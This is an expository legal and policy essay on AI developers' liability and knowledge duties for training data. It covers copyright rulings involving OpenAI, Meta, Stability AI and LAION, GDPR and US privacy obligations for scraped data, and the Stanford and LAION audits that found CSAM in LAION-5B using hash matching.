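In November 2024, two judges in the same Manhattan court reached opposite results in suits accusing OpenAI of removing authors' names, titles and copyright notices from articles used for training. Judge McMahon dismissed a claim by the news site Raw Story because it had not shown any concrete harm from the removal. Judge Rakoff let *The Intercept*, another news site, proceed with its claim that OpenAI had used extraction tools that left out this information. In California, Judge Orrick dismissed a similar claim by artists against Stability AI because the pictures Stable Diffusion produced were not identical to theirs.

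*Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, shows how much the second requirement depends on fair use. In March 2025 Judge Chhabria let the claim proceed on the theory that Meta had stripped copyright notices from books so that its model would not repeat them and reveal what it had trained on. The alleged stripping was much more deliberate than resizing a photograph, but three months later he ruled for Meta because he had decided, on the evidence before him, that the training was fair use and so there was no infringement to conceal.

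### When the user makes the copy

A developer can face claims over what its customers do, as well as over its own copies. The Supreme Court recently made knowledge much less important in claims about customers' conduct.

A monitoring company notified Cox Communications, which sells internet access to millions of households, of more than 160,000 instances of apparent piracy by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but record companies thought this far too little, sued, and won a verdict of about $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed it on 25 March 2026. As Crouch (2026) summarizes the decision in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*, the Court held that a provider is not liable for its users' infringement simply because it knows about it and keeps serving them.

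In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have allowed other grounds for liability (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

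Suppose a user types a prompt into an image generator and gets back a near-duplicate of a famous photograph. If the user counts as the person who made that copy, a claim against the developer concerns someone else's infringement, and *Cox* applies. The photographer could show that the developer had received a thousand complaints about such duplicates and still lose, unless the developer had encouraged users to make them or built the product for that purpose. *Cox* would not help the developer if a court decided that the developer's own servers had made the copy. The decision also did not abolish vicarious liability, a separate theory that applies to companies that profit from infringement they have the power to stop.

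The *Cox* test doesn't apply to the copies a developer makes in training, because they are made before the model has any users and involve nobody else's infringement. Stability has said that the training process for Stable Diffusion stored a copy of each image on rented Amazon servers, then made temporary copies in the memory of the chips doing the training. A developer can owe $750 for a picture it copied without knowing the picture existed, even if it owes nothing for a user's infringement that it knew all about.

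*Cox* may help a compiler such as LAION more than it helps a developer. An American court would probably treat any responsibility LAION has for the copies that developers download as contributory. LAION knew that people would make those copies, since it gave them a tool to do it. But after *Cox*, a copyright owner would have to argue that the list and the tool were tailored to *infringement*, which again depends on whether training is fair use.

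### What Stability had reason to believe

British law defines innocence more narrowly than American law but treats innocent infringers more leniently. Under section 97(1) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, an infringer pays no damages if it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that copyright existed in the work. The owner can still get other remedies, such as an order to stop. Believing that you had permission is not enough. The Kluwer Copyright Blog reports a 2012 case in which a drug-education charity put photographs on its website, honestly believing that the government had cleared them for use. The judge held that the charity had infringed and could not rely on section 97. The same would apply to a developer that thought scraping was allowed. Only a developer that reasonably believed the works were out of copyright could use the rule, and nobody could reasonably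 believe that about a crawl of the modern web.

Under British law, people who import or deal in infringing copies made by somebody else are liable only if they knew or had "reason to believe" that the copies infringed. A warning can help establish this, as in a dispute between the retailer Dunelm and Nouveau, a fabric company that had told Dunelm some of its stock infringed. According to Mondaq's *Can retailers avoid liability for selling copyright infringing goods*, the judge said that a retailer with reason to suspect infringement can come to have reason to believe it if the retailer "carries out no sensible inquiries" while the owner keeps complaining. This comes close to a duty to investigate, but only after a complaint.

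Getty tried to use the same part of the Act against Stability. It had first claimed that Stability infringed by training on its photographs, but it dropped that claim near the end of the trial because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy", which Stability had imported by letting British users download it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could qualify, but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. The claim failed because Stable Diffusion had never contained Getty's photographs.

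In case she was wrong about that, she also set out what Stability had known or had reason to believe. Stability called no witness on the subject, so she relied on documents, admissions and the evidence of its staff. She found four things:

- Stability knew that pictures like these were under copyright.
- It knew that the training sets came from LAION, which had filtered them out of Common Crawl.
- It knew or had reason to believe that the pictures had come off the internet without their owners' consent.
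- It knew or had reason to believe that they included works with Getty's watermark.

The judge was evidently satisfied with knowledge of the kinds of things in the collection and where they came from, since none of these findings concerned a particular photograph. Her findings don't bind later courts, because the claim had already failed. But they suggest that although such general knowledge helps a prosecutor very little in an American CSAM case, it could be nearly enough to prove knowledge in a British copyright case.

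On the fourth finding, the judge reasoned that the model could not have produced Getty's watermark unless it had trained on watermarked pictures. That proves what was in the data, but not that anyone at Stability knew before seeing the output. An internal chat from 7 June 2022 is better evidence of knowledge. The participants, including the chief executive, Emad Mostaque, discussed getting "watermarks out of the dataset" and expected "a ton of noise" whether or not the training turned out to be legal. Stability released version 2.0 more than five months later, after filtering its training data for watermarks with at least partial success. The judge did not think the case called for the extra damages that British courts can award for flagrant infringement.

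The pictures were also easy to find. The 12.3 million Getty items make up about one in 190 of the entries in LAION's English list, and every image on Getty's websites has a watermark. A Stability employee wrote in a 2024 chat that links "with getty in their domain are clearly coming from a getty website". Anyone with the list could have identified those links in 2022 with an ordinary text search.

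In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy, but refused Stability permission to appeal a limited finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026). The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, what Stability knew will matter a great deal. The appeal cannot settle whether training in Britain would infringe, because Getty withdrew that claim and the court never ruled on it.

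### A refusal that software can read

The Hamburg courts have dealt more directly with LAION's own conduct. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset. The picture came from an agency's website whose terms prohibited automated downloading and scraping, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* A person who read those terms would have known about the ban, but LAION's software did not check them.

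German law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing works in bulk by computer. The general one is open to anybody, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right, and for works online the reservation must be machine-readable. The other is for scientific research by non-commercial organisations, and owners cannot opt out of it. In September 2024, Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION on the research exception. The ruling still worried developers more than it reassured them, because the court also suggested in passing that ordinary written terms might count as machine-readable, now that software can interpret plain language.

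Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). According to heise online's *AI Training*, the court agreed that LAION could rely on the research exception and held that the plain-language reservation on the agency's site was not sufficient. Hogan Lovells reports that the case is now pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so neither point is final.

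In Germany, people who compile datasets for research currently do not have to notice a site's refusal to allow copying. Commercial compilers have to notice a refusal that their software can read, such as an entry in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The American rule on copyright notices is nearly the reverse, because a line of text meant for human readers can count against a company even if nobody there ever saw it. The German approach is easier to comply with, since a crawler can check robots.txt files billions of times with very little effort. But it disadvantages photographers like Kneschke, who sell through agencies and do not control how the agencies' websites are coded.

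LAION's exception also does not cover the people who use its list. A commercial developer that downloads the pictures makes new copies and needs its own legal basis. LAION's table has no column showing which sites had refused, so the developer must check for refusals again when it downloads the pictures. Later versions of the download tool, img2dataset, do part of this automatically by skipping any image whose server sends a "noai" signal, unless the user turns the check off. A developer that turns it off would find it hard to claim later that it did not know anyone objected.

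## Privacy law and the duty to find out

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas in a criminal case the prosecutor has to prove what the developer knew. Article 5(2) makes the organisation in charge of personal data responsible for following the rules and for being able to show that it did. A developer that says it does not know whose data it holds therefore has no defence and comes close to admitting a breach.

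Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, and the GDPR still protects it after someone posts it in public. Anna's birthday photograph is personal data, and LAION's row of text about her probably is too, since it includes her first name, her age and a link to a picture of her face.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has addressed AI training twice. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered questions from the Irish regulator about AI models in general. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) deal with scraping itself. They were published as a draft, open for public comment until 30 October 2026.

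### Who answers for the data

Most GDPR duties fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. If a developer hires a scraping company and tells it what to collect, the developer is the controller. If the developer downloads a dataset that somebody else compiled, the developer and the compiler are normally each the controller for what they do with the data. So a developer can't pass responsibility for its copy to LAION, and LAION is not, in principle, responsible for what developers do with the list. The draft guidelines don't cover organisations that scrape only to supply others, which may describe LAION, but the GDPR still applies to those organisations.

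LAION has sometimes taken a narrower view of its role. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed. Someone from LAION answered that the website was responsible, since the dataset's makers were "not hosting any of these images". This is a poor answer under the GDPR, which also covers collecting and consulting data, as LAION did when it scored the pictures.

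The duty to check also applies to companies that use a finished model. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects a company that deploys it to have appropriately assessed whether the developer built it unlawfully, including by looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later use.

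### The balancing test

A controller needs a legal basis before it starts. Consent is impractical, because a scraper has no contact with the people in its data, so private developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests". This basis has three conditions:

1. The developer has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would work equally well.
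3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the developer's.

The third condition depends on how private the data is and what people could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's examples, a person who posts on an open platform that warns its users about scraping can reasonably expect it, but users of a platform that blocks bots and forbids AI training can't be said to expect it. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no safeguards, fails the condition. A developer of a text model will generally meet it if it uses only open sources where people plainly published the material themselves, respects copyright objections, limits what the model can memorise, handles people's requests and says where its data came from.

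A developer cannot do this weighing without knowing roughly what its crawl collects. It has to know whether the crawl takes in family blogs and children's sites, because children's interests count for more, but it does not have to know about Anna in particular. The EDPB wants developers to settle this before they scrape, by defining what they will collect, mapping the data, and leaving out sites used mainly by minors. During and after collection, they should filter out items with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. In the terms used earlier, the GDPR requires general knowledge in some detail.

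Article 35 requires a controller to put much of this in writing. Before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must carry out an impact assessment that describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. In guidance adopted in 2017, EU regulators listed nine warning signs and said that two will usually make an assessment necessary. Training a model on a web-scale corpus shows at least three, because the corpus is very large, it includes data about children, and the technology is new.

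An impact assessment also leaves a dated record of what the company knew. If the company also operates in the United States and the assessment says that the corpus probably contains CSAM, a prosecutor there could use it to show that the company was aware of a high probability that the material was present. The GDPR does not exempt a company from the assessment because of this risk.

### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

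Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, such as a politician's speeches, but not a patient's file that a clinic has leaked. A large crawl will probably contain both kinds of data. The developer often can't tell which it has until after the download, and downloading already counts as processing. On a strict reading, almost every large web crawl therefore breaks Article 9.

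The EDPB looks for a way out in a 2019 case about search engines, *GC and Others*. The EU's Court of Justice held there that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant checking a result when the person concerned asked. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can protect a developer if four things are true:

- What it does is relevantly similar to what a search engine does.
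- It collected the sensitive data only incidentally.
- It could not easily have told whether such data was there, and so could not easily have kept it out.
- It takes steps to prevent the data from spreading.

Those steps include filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data as soon as anyone identifies it, testing whether people can extract it from the model, and monitoring what the model produces. The developer has to be able to prove that it took these steps.

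The comparison with search engines is weak because a search engine sends people to a page that its owner can still change or take down, while a developer keeps a copy and builds a product from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) was also much stricter with Russmedia, the operator of a Romanian classifieds site, than it has been with search engines. An anonymous user of the site had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in its users' advertisements and had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them.

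If courts decide that scraping is more like running that site than running a search engine, developers will have to do more than delete data on request. LAION would face more legal risk than a developer that keeps its corpus private, because LAION publishes its list of image links.

### Telling people

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned must tell that person it has the data, normally within a month. Developers object that nobody can do this for a web crawl. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it could not identify and locate people from raw, unstructured text.

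To write to the parents of a child who appears in scraped training data, a developer would first have to identify the child, which would invade the family's privacy more than the training did. Article 11 of the GDPR addresses this problem by not requiring controllers to gather extra information about people just to comply with the regulation.

Regulators largely accept that developers cannot always notify each person individually. Article 14 of the GDPR makes an exception where notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board says a developer can assess this for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. In its example, a developer with up to 20 years of social media and forum pages that have no direct identifiers can publish a notice on its website instead. A developer that fine-tunes a model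 on two years of discussion among 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, must write to each of them.

A public notice still has to describe the kinds of data and their sources as precisely as possible. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of domains and web addresses so that people can check for themselves. LAION, which published its table, did better at this than most commercial developers, but a searchable list also helps people who want to find someone else's private pictures.

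The EDPB concedes that scrapers may struggle to establish exactly what personal data they have, and that it is "not obvious" how they can then demonstrate compliance, but it says they must demonstrate it anyway. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) complains that the requirements are not always adjusted to reflect such admissions. That criticism is fairest for Article 9, where a developer must prove that its measures work against data it may be unable to recognise. It is weaker for data sources, since a developer can always record which websites it copied.

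### What OpenAI should have checked

In November 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the main finding was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. But the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the charge as failing to prove that OpenAI had identified a legal basis *before* it started processing personal data for training. On that view, a company breaks the law if it works out its justification after training, even if the justification is good.

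The Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026 because the case had belonged to Ireland since February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. That reason was unrelated to training data, and the judge did not consider whether the Garante was right about anything else. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine, which did not survive.

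Canadian regulators have published much fuller findings, under laws that rely more on consent than the GDPR does. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, concluded that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and without valid consent.

OpenAI did not let the investigators examine its systems, so they inferred the contents of its training data from the sources. The company had removed pirated material, adult sites and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal information, but it had not screened out social media or sites aimed at children. The regulators did not need to find a particular file to conclude that the training data "necessarily included" sensitive material such as medical information and details about children. OpenAI said that any personal information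 was incidental to collecting a large body of text, but Quebec's regulator replied that this did not change the company's obligations.

The regulators also pointed to a tool that OpenAI later built to mask private details in training data. OpenAI said that after some fine-tuning, the tool found 98–99% of the personal information in a standard test, with a false positive rate of 3–6%. The regulators concluded that "with innovation and forethought" OpenAI could have trained the older models less intrusively. That argument relies on hindsight, because a tool that works in 2026 may not have been feasible in 2021. OpenAI's failure to exclude children's websites is harder to excuse, because a list of addresses would have filtered out many of them.

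The four regulators disagreed about future models. The federal regulator accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for them, given the new tool and other safeguards. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators did not, because their laws set specific conditions for consent that better filtering does not meet.

A developer's state of mind still affects whether European regulators can fine it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach, though it is enough that the controller could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon in 2026 because the regulator had never assessed whether Amazon was negligent, even though the court agreed that Amazon had violated the GDPR. A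 developer that was reasonably unaware of a breach may therefore avoid a fine, but its processing is still unlawful.

### What American law leaves out

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. About twenty states have their own, but these typically exclude "publicly available" information, so a developer may have no privacy obligations to people for much of the data it scrapes.

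The exclusions vary in whether they cover information posted without the person's consent. Roughly, California and Virginia exclude information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully public because the person posted it or it appeared in widely distributed media. They also exclude information posted by someone the person shared it with, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. A photograph that a friend uploads without asking can therefore lose its protection. Colorado's exclusion is narrower. Apart from government records, it covers only information that the business has reason to believe the person made public.

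"Reasonable basis to believe" is a form of constructive knowledge, but here it works in the developer's favour. A developer that has never looked at a page can truthfully say that most things on the open web are there lawfully, though this argument would be much less convincing for a hospital record. The statutes do not make clear whether a developer can hold this belief about a whole crawl or needs some basis for each item. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink these exclusions because they do little to limit indiscriminate scraping.

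The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children, and to other services only if they have actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, says that general-audience services do not have to investigate their visitors' ages, which is nearly the opposite of the European rule.

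COPPA is also about information that a service collects *from* children. A crawler that copies Anna's picture from her parents' blog collects information about her from somebody else, so COPPA probably doesn't apply, even if the developer knows that she is six. But when the FTC revised its rules in 2025, it said that a children's website needs separate parental consent to give children's information to another company to train AI.

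The FTC's strongest remedy is to make a company delete its models. Everalbum, a photo-storage app, told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but it had turned it on by default for most of them. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models it had developed from their photos. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy the algorithms it had built with data from Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. According to the FTC, hundreds of Kurbo users who had claimed to be over 13 later corrected their birth dates to show that they were younger, and the app let them carry on. The company's own records therefore showed which of these users were children.

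Both companies had collected the data from their own users, and each had broken either a promise or a specific law about children. A developer that scrapes data has usually made no promise to the people it describes. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, but it would have to show substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh.

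### A passport in the crawl

Hong and colleagues found passport numbers in CommonPool, the DataComp project's collection of scraped images. CommonPool's makers had warned that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. Suppose a tenant emails a scan of her passport to a letting agency, which mistakenly puts it on a public web page with the caption "passport copy". A developer that sells its models in Europe and America then downloads the scan along with several billion other pictures.

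If the tenant lives in Lyon, the developer became the controller of her passport scan when it downloaded the file. It needed a legal basis beforehand, and she could hardly have expected strangers to train a model on her passport. Article 9 of the GDPR probably does not apply, since nationality is not on its list and a photograph counts as biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify someone. The developer did not have to write to her, but it should have tried to keep identity documents out, and searching the captions for the word "passport" takes little effort. If she finds the scan and complains, the regulator can find a breach without proving that anyone at the company saw it. A fine would require negligence, which is easier to show if the developer had read a warning like CommonPool's and done nothing.

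If she lives in Los Angeles, the first issue is whether the scan was "publicly available". She gave it to the agency for one purpose, which probably counts as restricting it to a specific audience, but the developer can argue that it reasonably believed the pictures were lawfully on the open web. If that argument fails, she can ask the developer what it holds about her. She probably can't make it delete the scan, because California's deletion right, as enacted, covers only data that a business collected from the consumer, and the scan came from the agency. She would have a stronger claim in Virginia, where the right extends to data obtained about a person. She couldn't sue the developer under either state's privacy statute for training on the scan, so she would have to rely on the state to take up her case.

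The FTC might seek deletion of a model if its developer had publicly promised to filter out identity documents and had not done so. A developer that had made no promises and had not searched its data would face less risk.

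## Audits that match files against known illegal images

How much a developer should have known depends partly on what a check would have found, and a workable check for CSAM existed before LAION did. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, software that recognises copies of abuse images already on a list. Facebook, Reddit and other large platforms use it to scan what their users upload. LAION relied on its own filters when it published LAION-5B in March 2022, and it didn't compare the collection with any list of known images until after the Stanford findings.

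### Exact and perceptual hashes

LAION calculated exact hashes (MD5 and SHA-1) for LAION-5B, which change completely when someone shrinks or re-saves a picture. A match is very strong evidence that two files are the same image. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American reports of CSAM, has told Congress that images with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash are identical, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024). The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that a picture is not a known illegal image, because websites routinely shrink and re-save pictures.

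A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks, so pictures that look alike get similar hashes. PhotoDNA turns a picture grey and scales it to 400 by 400 pixels, as *Do You See What I See?* (2022) describes, then reduces it to 1,152 bits by steps that Microsoft has never published. To compare two hashes, software treats them as lists of numbers, x and y, and calculates the distance between them, usually √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². Any distance below a chosen threshold counts as a match. Resizing, cropping or recolouring a picture should change its hash only slightly, so PhotoDNA can still recognise it. However, *CaseLinker* (2026) notes that such systems cannot detect material that nobody has hashed.

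Raising PhotoDNA's matching threshold makes it miss fewer altered copies but produce more false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran leaked PhotoDNA code on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and compared every pair. Earlier researchers had recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, which they thought would catch more than 99% of altered copies without any false matches. At 150, the software wrongly matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the pairs that look the same to a person. At 175, it missed 17.8% but made 32 false matches. Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold it uses. Celebrity portraits are a poor substitute for CSAM, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could not get access to.

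### Who has the lists

Child-protection organisations compile the lists. The main ones for LAION were NCMEC, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). Their staff can legally look at suspected images, and the IWF has a written agreement with British prosecutors that lets it download and keep them. Most American institutions lack such permission.

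Hashes let people check files against known illegal images without viewing them. A researcher can send a link to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetches the picture and reports whether it matches, so the picture never reaches the researcher's computer. A dataset's compiler that has already calculated hashes for its own files can compare them with a list of hashes of known illegal images.

The organisations do not publish their lists, and Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's workings secret, because offenders could use either to evade detection. *Do You See What I See?* notes that this secrecy also prevents independent audits. It also means a small compiler has to ask for access. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member replied to mattmdjaga that they did not think LAION had all of NCMEC's MD5 and SHA hashes.

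### LAION's own filters

Schuhmann set out LAION's filters in a list of numbered steps in August 2021. When the Stanford findings came out, LAION pointed to steps 6 to 9 as its specific measures against CSAM:

6. CLIP compares each picture with a list of categories, such as "selfie", "landscape", "porn" and "sex".
7. If the two closest categories are both sexual, the software tags the picture "NSFW" (not safe for work). If only one is, the tag is "UNSURE", and if neither is, "UNLIKELY".
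8. The software drops any picture tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" whose caption has a word related to children or teenagers.
9. CLIP compares the pictures with categories related to children, and the software drops a picture if either of its two closest categories is one of these.

Step 9 must also have been limited to pictures with suspicious tags, or it would have removed all ordinary pictures of children, such as birthday photos. The protection for children therefore depended on the tags from step 7. In LAION's hand check, the tagger flagged 73 harmless images and missed most of the sexual ones, so it would also miss many sexual images of children.

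Schuhmann was relaxed about false alarms, which was reasonable because LAION had far more pictures to choose from than it needed. The choice of terms was a bigger problem. According to David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, LAION looked for the term "underaged". People who post abuse images do not caption them that way, and the word describes a legal category, while CLIP has learned what things look like.

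For LAION-5B, LAION replaced the three tags with the unsafe score, which a separate classifier calculates from a picture's CLIP embedding. The score does not distinguish adults from children, so legal pornography and CSAM can both score close to 1. The score is therefore very useful for deciding which images to check first, but a high score is not proof that an image is CSAM.

### How the Stanford audit worked

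Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied harmful uses of the internet. In 2023 he got a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a LAION-5B link with a Spanish caption that seemed to describe child abuse. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that his team sent a sample to PhotoDNA and got no hits. An auditor who stopped there would have had no evidence of a problem.

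Scanning all of LAION-5B would have taken Thiel 37 years, because Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepted only about five links a second by default. From September, he instead sent it a sample of the entries most likely to be CSAM, based on their captions and especially their unsafe scores. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead.

When PhotoDNA reported a match, Thiel passed the link to C3P, whose staff could look at the picture and determine whether it was CSAM. This check mattered for both the final count and the next stage, in which Thiel used the confirmed images as starting points for a nearest-neighbour search. That search finds the pictures whose CLIP embeddings are closest to a given picture's, so if an unrelated picture had been included by mistake, the search would have returned more pictures like it.

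MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the LAION-5B images with non-English captions. PhotoDNA found 27 matches there. A nearest-neighbour search on those 27 produced 2,773 new candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, or 43 different images once duplicates were removed. One in 22 of the live neighbours was therefore a match, compared with one in 2.6 million in LAION's later count for the whole collection. Searching near even a few confirmed images finds others much faster than searching at random.

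Thiel used two further checks to find images that PhotoDNA might miss. He ran unmatched images through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which estimates whether an image is CSAM even if it has not been identified before, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. He also compared NCMEC's exact hashes with the hashes in the dataset's metadata, which he could do even for images whose links no longer worked.

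Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts had validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The other 2,218 may include real matches, because nobody can confirm a picture that has gone offline. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that C3P confirmed matches "where possible".

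Many of the hits came from websites devoted to nudity or teenage models, and whoever compiled the dataset could have excluded those sites by address. Others came from Reddit, Twitter, WordPress and mainstream pornography sites, so a list of banned websites would have removed only some of the hits.

Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it." Stability AI answered that it had trained its models on a filtered subset. Thiel replied, in effect, that the early Stable Diffusion models had used a broad cross-section of the data, including images with high unsafe scores. Most of the CSAM Thiel found had an unsafe score above 0.9, and LAION supplied that score with every link. As an ordinary first measure, a developer could have dropped every row scored above 0.9 with one line of code before downloading any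 images, without a hash list or anyone's permission.

### What LAION found when it checked

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only one day before the report came out, though Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair because anyone could still download the links during the delay.

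LAION then obtained hash lists from the IWF, C3P and Thiel, and compared them with the hashes it had calculated in early 2023. LAION reported these matches in August 2024:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching entries in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All sources, without double counting | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

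The matches from the three sources add up to 2,861, so some of the 2,236 entries evidently matched more than one list. LAION removed all 2,236 and says they include the 1,008 that Thiel's team had validated.

For most of 2023, LAION had everything it needed for this check on its own computers except the lists. It already had a partnership with the IWF when it took the dataset down, but the IWF's list would have matched only 18 entries. C3P's list was about six times as long and matched more than 60 times as many. LAION could therefore have checked in good faith against the IWF's list and concluded that it hardly had a problem.

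LAION also used the unsafe score to remove material that was not on any list. It said that the overwhelming majority of the matches had scored above 0.99 and that the lowest had scored 0.95. The second figure is puzzling, because the same report mentions 92 of Thiel's samples that scored below 0.95. LAION released two versions of the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B:

- The *research* version leaves out images that score above 0.95 if their captions also contain suspicious keywords, which child-protection organisations helped to choose. That removed about 65 million images, or 1.1% of the collection.
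- The *research-safe* version leaves out most sexual images by removing those that score above 0.45. That removed about 176 million, or 3%.

Thiel had worried that cleaning a public dataset would create a guide to CSAM, since anyone could compare the old and new versions to see which links were missing. Comparing the original with Re-LAION-5B yields tens of millions of missing links, nearly all of them irrelevant, and doesn't show which 2,236 were on the lists. A developer can therefore remove the known CSAM from an old copy by deleting every link missing from the new version, without learning which files were illegal. This partly solves the problem of lawyers advising developers not to look.

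### Is 2,236 a ceiling or a floor?

LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links leading to potential CSAM known to its partners. It argued that many of the links were probably dead, and that the result refuted claims of many thousands of such links in the dataset. Thiel had called the lower count of validated images in his report "inherently a significant undercount".

The disagreement is partly about what to count. LAION wanted to know how many links still led to CSAM in 2024, so dead links didn't count. Estimating what a developer downloaded in 2022 requires including dead links, because many of them presumably worked then. LAION estimated that 1,228 of its 2,236 matches were dead links.

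LAION's own table shows a more serious weakness in its claim. The IWF and C3P lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 entries, so LAION found at least 1,089, or nearly half, only because Thiel supplied their hashes. The two lists contained 16 million hashes from two of the world's main child-protection organisations, but they cannot have been complete if they missed that many of the suspected images LAION counted.

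An exact-hash search would miss images that nobody had reported, altered copies of listed images, and any image whose link had died or changed before LAION calculated its hashes. It probably missed even some of Thiel's images for some of these reasons. He supplied 3,114 hashes, but only 1,714 entries matched, and LAION does not explain the gap. If all the hashes came from pictures behind LAION's own links, the comparison missed at least some images that another auditor had already found in the same dataset.

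The number of images everyone missed is much harder to estimate. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found. Applied to the 1,008 validated images, that gives roughly 2,000 to 5,000, a range that includes LAION's 2,236. Applied to all 3,226 suspected entries, it gives 6,500 to 16,000. Nobody has tested the higher figure, and LAION was right not to treat a guess as a measurement. But for the collection as it stood in 2022, 2,236 is much closer to a minimum than a maximum. It isn't a strict minimum, because LAION never looked at the images and some of the listed ones may not be illegal everywhere.

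### NudeNet

NudeNet, a dataset that researchers use to build nudity detectors, is much smaller than LAION-5B, with more than 700,000 images. In October 2025 C3P announced that it had found nearly 680 images there that it knew or suspected were CSAM or other harmful material involving minors (Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*). That is about one in 1,000, some 2,500 times the rate LAION measured. More than 120 of the images showed victims who had already been identified or were known to C3P.

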